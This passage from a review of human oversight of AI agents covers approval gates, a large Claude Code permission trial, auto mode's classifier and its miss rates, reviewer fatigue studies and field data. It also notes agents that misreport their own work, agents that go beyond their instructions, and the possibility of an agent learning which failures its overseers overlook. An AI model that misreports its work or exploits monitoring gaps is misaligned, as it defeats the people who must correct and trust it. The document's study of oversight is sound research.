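A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant works with tools such as email or payment services. Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model, one as the agent and one as the "human". The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the "human" learned to oversee at 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

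The simulation shows that two separately trained models can learn from a shared score when to call for oversight. It assumes that oversight works, since asking and overseeing together always make a risky step safe. The 99.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how many errors a person would catch.

The paper's central theorem also depends heavily on its assumptions. Under certain conditions, if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the human can't end up worse off. When the agent and the human have the same score, this is true by definition, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. They prove weaker versions for scores that differ by a limited amount, but an agent trained to finish quickly may value a payment very differently from the clerk who answers for it.

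### A penalty that enters as an assumption

*The Intervention Penalty* (2026) proposes that frequent human checkpoints worsen a coding agent's work, much as micromanagement can worsen an employee's. Its simulation suggests that how often humans intervene may predict poor results better than the remaining differences in capability do.

Before reporting the penalty as a result, the paper treats it as a hypothesis, first expressing it as a formula and then exploring it in simulation. A simulation can show what such a penalty would imply, but not that it exists. Suppose a simulation takes two points off the quality of the work for every checkpoint. Work with ten checkpoints will then lose 20 points, and checkpoint frequency will look like a strong predictor of quality if the agents' abilities differ by less than that.

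The paired runs with and without a rule showed that interruptions can do damage, but the amount varied greatly between agents. To measure a penalty from human checkpoints, researchers would have to randomly assign different numbers of checkpoints to real runs.

### Approval gates bundled with other changes

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, ran real language-model agents through social science studies, from the research question to the draft paper. Without constraints, 72 of 100 runs had a critical failure, such as an invented reference or a question that the data couldn't answer, compared with 16 of 100 runs of their own system, HLER.

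HLER has three approval gates, at which a person decides on the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. It also replaces the data processing and statistics code that the model would otherwise write with fixed programs. Only the 80 runs added to the 200 main ones can separate the effects of these two changes.

| Failure rate (20 runs each) | With gates | Without gates |
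|---|---|---|
| Fixed programs | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the model | 45% | 70% |

The failure rate was 15 points lower with the gates in one row (4 failures against 7) and 25 points lower in the other (9 against 14). But Fisher's exact test gives *p*-values of about 0.48 and 0.20, and pooling the rows doesn't bring *p* below 0.05. The gates may well help, but the 56-point difference in the main experiment isn't an estimate of their effect.

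The definition of failure also favours the gates. If a person refuses to publish a flawed study, the run counts as a success because the gate contained the problem, so a gatekeeper who refused everything would have a failure rate of zero.

The method for establishing cause and effect was inadequate in 35% of HLER's main runs, compared with 69% of runs without constraints. Only 16% of the main runs counted as failures, presumably because the gates had stopped many of the others with inadequate methods. HLER therefore cut the rate of inadequate methods by about half, while the headline failure rate fell by more than three-quarters.

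Stopping bad work is a legitimate purpose for a gate, but a fair assessment would also count the sound studies it refused and the time people spent on it. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the gatekeepers' time, attention or disagreements, so a company can't tell from the experiment how careful its own reviewers would have to be.

### Checking a modelled reviewer

The most useful check is to vary the assumptions and see whether the preferred rule changes. Suppose a company is choosing between two rules for its payment agents. The broad rule raises 14 alarms an hour and flags 95% of harmful payments, while the narrow one raises 6 an hour and flags 70%. One clerk reviews the alarms, taking an average of 4 minutes on each.

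| Assumption | Harmful payments stopped, broad rule | Harmful payments stopped, narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, and the clerk is always right | 95% | 70% |
| Supervision with 5 minutes to recall a payment, and the clerk is always right | 8% | 37% |
| Approval, and the clerk catches 60% under the heavy load and 90% under the light one | 57% | 63% |

The broad rule gives the best result only when payments wait for review and the clerk never tires. If a report on the simulation included only the first row, a company whose clerks resemble those in the third row would choose the wrong rule.

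To find out which row applies, the company needs data from its own reviewers. Its logs already show when alarms arrive, whether they come in groups and how long reviews take. Error rates are harder to obtain because nobody knows which approved payments were harmful. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known errors to the approval stream and recording how many the reviewers catch under their normal load. For old cases, it suggests first using ample time and resources to establish the right answer.

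Estimating a clerk's catch rate takes a fair number of planted errors. If the clerk catches 30 out of 50, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 46% to 72%. To learn how the rate changes with workload, the company would need a similar number of planted errors at each of several workloads. The planted errors should also be rare enough that the clerk doesn't become unusually alert.

A model of reviewers has to include both their speed and their accuracy. A reviewer who stops reading will clear the queue faster, so a model fitted only to review times would make careless approval look like an improvement. After fitting the model to both, the company can use it to predict delays and catch rates for a held-back period or a new alarm threshold, then compare the predictions with what its reviewers actually do.

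## Experiments with people as reviewers

Simulated reviewers get bored only if the model includes boredom. Researchers were already studying boredom in people in the 1940s. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, a task modelled on radar watchkeeping, and found that they missed more jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare signals *vigilance*.

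Reviewers find a reliable machine harder to monitor because they seldom find anything wrong. In a 1997 review, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". Frequent false alarms encourage disuse. Misuse includes complacency, in which people monitor a reliable system less closely, and automation bias, in which they accept its suggestions even when these are wrong.

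Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more a system does by itself, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, which leaves the operator least prepared when the system most needs help. A clerk who paid invoices by hand for years knows which suppliers round their totals, but may forget after two years of clicking "approve". Attention can lapse within an hour, but skill takes months to fade, so most experiments on AI agents, which last about an hour, are too short to show the loss of skill.

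### One dangerous command among the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, on most subscription plans. In this mode a language model acting as a classifier, rather than the user, allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an unusually large trial of human approval.

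A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked with the agent in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if approved. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

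| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode's classifier stopped 89%. Without any check, all of the commands would have run, so on this measure the uplift was 13.6 percentage points for human approval and 89 for the classifier.

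Using both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. A second reviewer is most useful when they catch different errors from the first, but the testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. This decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. If they had kept refusing at the early rate, the overall refusal rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%.

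Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If the position wasn't random, some of the decline may reflect which testers reached the fiftieth prompt, since those who click quickly may get there more often.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic explained in an earlier engineering post that auto mode sends only some actions to the classifier. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without this check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them later. The user's narrow permissions still apply, but auto mode suspends any that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. The classifier checks the remaining actions, including most system commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

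It works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. The model reasons about an action at length only if the filter flags it. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

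The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. The agent therefore can't argue for an action's approval, and instructions planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans incoming content for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

When the classifier blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually continues by looking for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach twenty blocks. Three mistaken blocks in a row are more likely than that rate suggests, because an agent that retries a misunderstood action may be blocked for the same reason each time.

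A user in auto mode is thus on the loop at most, and moves into the loop after a fallback. The trial didn't test people brought in this way. They have a good reason to read carefully, because a classifier has just flagged the agent's actions three times. The testers were partway through a stream of routine prompts and had no such reason. But people brought in by a fallback may have gone hours without following the agent's work.

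### How far the trial carries

The trial is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands when prompts arrive in a steady stream, but its exact figures may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers had none of their own files or projects at stake, which could have made them careless, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful. Each tester also saw only one dangerous prompt, of one general kind.

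The trial's published results don't include false alarms, and a catch rate means little without them. Auto mode has a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but that figure comes from other data and an earlier version, and there is no matching figure for the testers.

Because the command was "clearly dangerous", the trial also tested whether people were paying attention and hardly tested an advantage they have over a classifier, which is knowing what they meant. In most of the real misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history, and the user knows this better than any classifier.

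Finally, Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent stress test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because the classifier doesn't review some file edits. In a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't make people safe. But he points to the 11% of commands that auto mode missed and asks for more independent confirmation. He is most worried about planted instructions, such as a malicious software package presented as a routine setup step.

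Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test attacks that use planted instructions, with ten attempts at each of 72 scenarios. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test shows little about what auto mode added.

In the engineering post, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. Its product documentation, *Permission modes*, warns against using auto mode in place of review on sensitive operations. The trial's baseline was typical approval, and the typical reviewer in it was not careful.

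### Checking an agent's finished work

The trial recorded whether people refused a command, but not how they made mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues observed reviewers more closely in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a built-in test in two, and passed the test but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants could read, run and change the code before handing it over, and the researchers had told them the test covered only basic functions.

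Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants who missed a defect had usually done some checking. In one task, the agent's code for totalling a member's charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. The table shows participants' progress on the hidden defects. They did three tasks in each round, and between rounds they saw the results for their first three solutions.

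| What participants did | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the built-in test | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

Participants checked no more often in the second round, but they chose better checks and understood the results better. The improvement in fixing defects remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks (*p* = 0.009). Every participant received the feedback, though, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

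A visible failure may also make people more alert, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task that had failed the built-in test, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this only suggestive, since those 11 cases came from six people.

A better display might help reviewers choose what to check. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first tried three ways to summarise a web-browsing agent's work. The 12 participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, so the gap is uncertain. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable, and a flowchart mainly shows the process.

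The researchers then built the list into a new interface and compared it with the old one in a study of 12 other people. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Old display | New display | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to judge, when they caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
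| Confidence when they missed an error (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The four-point gain in accuracy means 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers.

### Watching an agent while it works

In all these experiments, people judged a single request or finished work. On-the-loop supervision also requires people to notice a problem while the agent is moving on to something else. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people run a browsing agent on three tasks at once. The participants could edit the agent's plan or take over. Of the 31 attempts that finished without hitting time limits or technical errors, 16 gave a wrong result.

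One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three arrived at the correct answer. Noticing an error and fixing it are separate steps in oversight, and participants did poorly at both. The study had no unsupervised runs for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much human oversight improved the results.

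In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied supervision on websites with dark patterns, which are designs meant to manipulate visitors, such as pre-ticked boxes and wording that tricks people into agreeing. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

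People avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when alone and 85% of the time when supervising, averaged over 16 designs. The paper describes supervision as better on 14 of the 16, but its figures show that the avoidance rate under supervision was higher on ten, the same on four and lower on two.

The comparison is with a person working alone, not with an unwatched agent, so it doesn't measure the uplift from supervision. Tested without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulative designs and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Supervisors avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on those 11, but this may be due more to Operator than to them. On the five where Operator asked the user, supervisors avoided it only 54% of the time, which is still better than the 33% for people working alone.

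Some of the improvement came from people ending the task when the agent did something unexpected. Ending the task avoids the manipulation but leaves the purchase or subscription unfinished, which a measure of completed tasks would count as a disruption. Supervisors reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone, and several said they had looked only at what the agent selected.

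*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest of these experiments to directly comparing forms of oversight. In it, 48 people used four oversight strategies on live websites. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but people using them were not correspondingly better at stopping such an action once it became visible.

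Counting the harmful actions a reviewer stops can give a misleading measure of oversight. Suppose that, over 100 tasks, an agent attempts 20 harmful actions and the reviewer stops 40% of them, so eight are stopped and 12 get through. If reviewing the agent's plan first halves the number of attempts and the reviewer still stops 40%, four are stopped and six get through. A company that counted only the stopped actions would conclude that its oversight had got worse.

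Chen and colleagues also found that people's interventions depended on the controls they had and on whether a risky moment seemed to need judgement. Greater involvement alone didn't make oversight effective.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that these failures will get worse, because "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer must stay attentive, know what the agent is currently doing and have enough skill to recognise a mistake. When the agent does the work, overseers lose the practice that maintains their skill. The agent also produces more text than anyone can read, so overseers turn to shortcuts.

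They cite *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), an interview study of 17 experienced developers. Some assumed that the agent would do what its plan said, or that code was correct if it passed its tests. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants described almost exactly the same reliance on tests.

The argument also extends to training. Developers often use people's approvals to improve their models. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, simplified summaries, which make careless review easier in the next round. An agent might even learn which failures its overseers overlook. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, in a position paper without new data.

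The decline from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's trial suggests that attention fades during a session. It doesn't suggest that the testers lost any skill, since they may have been just as alert the next morning. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence of lasting effects comes from studies of other uses of AI, including early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

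Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence to the contrary. People with more experience of AI agents were no worse at fixing hidden defects than those with less, although 36 participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Reviewers may also have good reasons to check less. In interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues found that some deliberately skipped checks on work that didn't matter much. A clerk who stops examining $10 payments from an agent that is nearly always right may be sensibly saving effort. But one interviewee, a student, described coding skills getting "rusty" from generating everything with AI. A clerk whose skills had faded in the same way could no longer check a payment properly, even when it was needed.

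Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment improved between rounds, which gives the objection some support, but they learned of mistakes they would otherwise never have discovered, and few reviewers at work get such feedback.

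The paper proposes six groups of remedies.

| Remedy | An example for the clerk |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | Record a view of the invoice before seeing the agent's |
| Fewer, better-chosen decisions | Review related payments together, after automatic checks |
| Monitoring the reviewer | Track review times and plant known errors |
| Training | Process some invoices without the agent |
| Scheduling | Take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
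| Role design | Give reviewers no targets for the number of approvals |

Experiments with AI advice suggest that friction can reduce overreliance, though users tend to dislike it. Anthropic's trial gives some support for asking people less often, because the classifier did far better than the testers at the decisions it would take over from them. Automatic checks can also mislead people, as the built-in test misled the participants who trusted it.

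Review time looks useful to monitor, but it is an imperfect measure of careful review. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Confidence ratings, heart rate and breathing didn't distinguish the two. Part of the extra time went on the repair itself, however, and a reviewer who knows that the company tracks review times can leave an invoice open without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people can game such measures and that employers can use them for workplace surveillance.

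Some evidence also supports choosing skilled reviewers. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The case for breaks is weaker than it seems, because Anthropic's trial didn't test them. Even if a break fully restored a tester's attention, the tester would go back to catching only about one dangerous command in six.

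### What planted errors can and can't measure

Researchers plant errors because real ones are too rare. If one payment in 2,000 is harmful and a clerk reviews 200 a day, the clerk will see a harmful one about every ten working days and need about two years to see 50. With planted errors, researchers can compare displays, workloads or oversight strategies, and find out whether reviewers failed to look, looked in the wrong place or misread what they saw.

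These experiments make errors far more common than they are in real work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, and in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, half the answers were wrong. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, half the requests were harmful, and even volunteers with the most basic screen refused 45% of the harmful ones. That is more than three times the rate in Anthropic's trial, where each tester saw only one harmful request. The studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast is what we would expect from vigilance research.

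The results also depend on which errors are planted. Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the hidden defects depending on the programming task, so the same 36 people could have looked like excellent reviewers if the defects had been easier. An average over a handful of planted errors is weak evidence of how well people will catch an agent's mistakes in other work, particularly the kinds nobody thought to plant.

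Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. After seeing their first results, one participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. Planting errors only rarely avoids this, but if alertness does fade after a single correct task, errors planted once a month would measure vigilance without doing much to maintain it.

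A one-hour session is too short to show whether overseeing an agent erodes skill. To find out, a company could randomly assign some clerks to supervise the payment agent for six months while others keep processing invoices by hand, then have both groups judge the same difficult invoices without the agent. Testing everyone at the start as well would show whether the supervisors had lost skill or the other clerks had gained it.

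## Evidence from agents in use

Companies that run agents collect far more data than any laboratory, and the data come from reviewers who face real errors and have other duties. But in most of these data, people or software decided when to intervene based on how the work was going, so the effect of intervening is hard to isolate. A randomised experiment in customer service partly avoids this problem.

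### Supervising an agent that talks to customers

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In August 2024, the company was introducing an agent that could handle standard enquiries from start to finish. The company randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise the agent on these enquiries for 17 days while handling all their other chats themselves. Another 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. The researchers compared how each group's results changed from the two weeks before the experiment.

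This was on-the-loop supervision, although the paper's title uses the term "human-in-the-loop". The agent replied to customers by default, and a worker could take over at any time. One algorithm checked for signs of frustration and another for requests the agent couldn't handle. Either could pass the chat to the worker, who then finished it.

The data cover 680,676 chats, of which 5.8% were standard enquiries.

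| Chats | Duration | Customers who returned with the same issue within a week | Rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3.2% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Standard enquiries | −16.8% | No clear change | −0.41 |
| All other chats | −1.8% | No clear change | +0.09 |

The supervised agent was faster than people, but customers rated it lower. It may also have solved slightly fewer problems. Repeat contacts on standard enquiries rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 5.2. The estimated rise was 2.5 points, and statistically significant, when the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day.

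Workers who supervised an agent did slightly better on the chats it never touched. They switched away from these chats less often, presumably because the agent was doing some of their other work. A company that measured only the agent's chats would have missed this benefit. But the overall balance depends on the agent handling only a small share of the chats. If it had handled half of them with the same effects, the average rating would have fallen by about 0.16.

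The experiment shows what happened when Alibaba replaced some human work with a supervised agent. It doesn't measure how much supervision improved the results, because no group had an unsupervised agent.

### What brought the worker in

To find out when human help worked, Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 of the agent's chats by why a worker had joined. They matched each chat with a similar one that a worker in the other group had handled from the start.

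| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm flagged frustration | 9% | +41% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (*p* < 0.1) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

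(The paper reads differences in logarithms directly as percentages, which is inaccurate for large changes. The exact equivalents are 21%, 50% and 10% longer, and 48% shorter.)

When the agent reached a technical limit, workers made up for it but took extra time. They did much worse once the customer was frustrated. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative usually did so earlier, and their chats had better results than chats with a frustration alarm. The claim that early intervention works well needs some qualification, because customers in these chats also gave lower ratings than the matched customers, and the fall in repeat contacts could be due to chance.

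Workers seemed to try less hard after a frustration alarm. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with about 10 after the other kinds of takeover, and by a language model's assessment they asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest the cause is learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says in the Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers who specialise in taking over after such alarms would need extra training, incentives and recognition.

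Other explanations are possible. Frustration alarms tend to come late in a chat, when there may be less left to say. Alibaba also paid workers only by volume for standard enquiries, with a quality bonus only on their other chats, so they had little financial reason to work hard on rescuing a difficult chat.

These comparisons are weaker than the main one because Alibaba randomised the workers but not the reasons for taking over. The researchers matched chats on twelve variables, including the topic, the worker's record and the tone of the customer's first message, but whether a customer becomes frustrated depends on what happens after the chat begins. For example, two customers may open with the same polite question when only one has a refund claim that nobody can grant.

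Suppose the agent has no effect on ratings. Whoever serves them, 10% of customers become angry and give a rating of 2, while the rest give 4. If researchers select only the angry customers in the agent's group, their average rating is 2. The matched customers in the other group started out the same way, but only 10% of them became angry, so their average is 3.8. The agent and its supervisors would appear to have lowered ratings by 1.8 points.

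Some of the 0.93-point drop after frustration alarms probably arises this way. The same bias should raise ratings in chats where nobody stepped in, because those chats raised no alarm. Their ratings were still 0.86 points lower, which makes this drop the more convincing of the two. When each drop is multiplied by its share of chats, the chats that no worker entered account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings, and those where a worker stepped in after a frustration alarm account for less than a fifth.

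Wang and colleagues think these customers disliked the agent's style, since they came back with the same problem no more often than the matched customers did. If so, better rescues would recover only a small part of the lost ratings.

The data also can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of frustration, because frustration takes time to build up. Alibaba could have tested timing by making the frustration alarm more sensitive for a random half of the chats. Instead, it gave the agent to all workers the day after the experiment ended, which removed the comparison group.

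### Approvals and harm in Claude Code

Anthropic reported in August 2026, alongside its trial with 1,053 testers, that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes.

A high approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. If one command in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. The rejected plans show that users are willing to refuse. But a plan contains many choices that a user might want to change, while most single commands are routine. The trial is much better evidence of inattention.

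Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing permission for some shell commands. Most of these permissions covered an entire programming language, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Reviewers can't refuse commands they never see, so a test in which every user sees every prompt would overstate the protection that approval gives in ordinary use.

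Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval with harm in auto mode. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. There was a gap at every level of severity the company tested.

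These figures can't establish that auto mode prevented the harm. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious harm. If the systems flag those 63 and 937 others under manual approval, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag those 63 and 2,562 others in auto mode, perhaps because blocked attempts also trigger flags, the rate is 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe.

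Users also chose their own mode. Those who follow Anthropic's advice to review sensitive operations themselves will do their riskiest work under manual approval, and this alone could produce more serious harm in that mode. If cautious people prefer to approve each action, that could instead reduce the harm seen there. The post doesn't give the number of flagged sessions, so readers can't calculate the margin of error.

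The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that business users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, since productive developers may have adopted it first. When the company made auto mode the default, it could have switched a random half of accounts first and compared all sessions, flagged or not, between the two halves.

### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users tend to move from approval towards supervision. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

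Anthropic sees the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but it could also result from the switch away from approving every action. A user who approves every action can correct the agent at the next prompt and seldom needs to interrupt. Without those prompts, interrupting is the only way to correct the agent before it stops, so interruptions can rise even if the user intervenes less overall.

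Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases users were adding technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder work, and that the product's default settings steer new users towards approval. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so the differences between new and experienced users may not show how any one person changes.

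Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The models and the product were improving at the same time, and a better agent needs less correction, so these trends are not evidence that intervening less improved the results.

Data from outside the company raise similar difficulties. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and objected to the agent's work in 45.7%. They kept 65.0% of what the agent produced when it wrote nearly all of the code they saved to the project, and 55.9% when they shared the writing with it.

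Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher figure might mean that the agent did better work or that users checked less. They also found about 3.2 times as many security flaws per line in the code that agents wrote almost alone. That fits the second explanation better, although the projects may have differed in other ways.

Logs of user objections omit problems the user didn't notice. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in 20,574 sessions where a developer had corrected or resisted the agent. Only 9% of the episodes had a visible resolution. In 91% of those, the user had to correct the agent explicitly, so the logs show users resolving the problem this way in about 8.5% of all episodes. In 23% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming success too early. Users who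 believed such a report would have had no reason to object, so their cases wouldn't be in the count.

### Estimating the effect of a warning from past runs

Some systems are designed to calculate from their own logs whether an intervention helped. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) describes Governor, software that labels each step of an agent's run as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. When it detects a pattern that seems risky, such as twelve exploring steps in a row, it adds a warning to the agent's instructions without any human involvement.

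Deng studied 347 runs of one agent system over eight days. The success rate was 88.1% in the 101 runs before Governor started and 94.3% in the 246 runs afterwards. Governor changes a rule's threshold only if a chi-square statistic with Yates's correction exceeds 3.84. The same formula gives about 3.1 for the before-and-after difference, which is below that cutoff. Deng acknowledges that the tasks may also have changed from one week to the next.

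For each warning, Governor estimates what would have happened without it by using the success rate of past runs that had similar features and received no intervention. This takes less computation than replaying the run from the moment of decision, but it works only if the past runs were otherwise comparable. If a rule always fires on a certain pattern, the runs with that pattern and no warning must come from an earlier period or from before someone changed the threshold, and they may have involved different tasks.

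Comparing runs in which a rule fired with runs in which none did is simpler but has a larger flaw. The first group succeeded 96.4% of the time and the second 86.8%, but Deng notes that the second group consisted mostly of short runs, and that those that failed did so before any rule could fire. A run has to last a while to receive a warning, so the runs with warnings had already passed the early steps where many failures happen.

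A warning that has no effect can still appear to raise the success rate. In a hypothetical set of 100 runs, 40 end within five steps, and 34 of those succeed. The other 60 receive the warning at step six, and 58 succeed. The success rate is 97% with the warning and 85% without it. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients must live long enough to start a treatment, which can make the treatment seem to prolong life.

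Deng's decision to retire one rule is easier to defend. The rule was meant to cut off long runs, on the assumption that they were failing. But runs of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time, so the rule would mostly interrupt runs that were going to succeed. Counting only runs that survived the early steps doesn't bias this argument, because the rule acts only on those runs.

The paper also says that the rule hurt performance, but its figures don't show this. All 43 runs in which the rule fired succeeded. This doesn't prove the rule was harmless, because long runs nearly always succeeded anyway.

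Randomly assigning warnings when a rule fires would remove most of these problems. The software could deliver a random half of the warnings and only record the rest. By then, runs in both groups would have lasted about equally long and shown the same pattern. This test would need many more runs than Deng had, because only about seven of the 193 runs with a warning failed.

### Before, during and after a run

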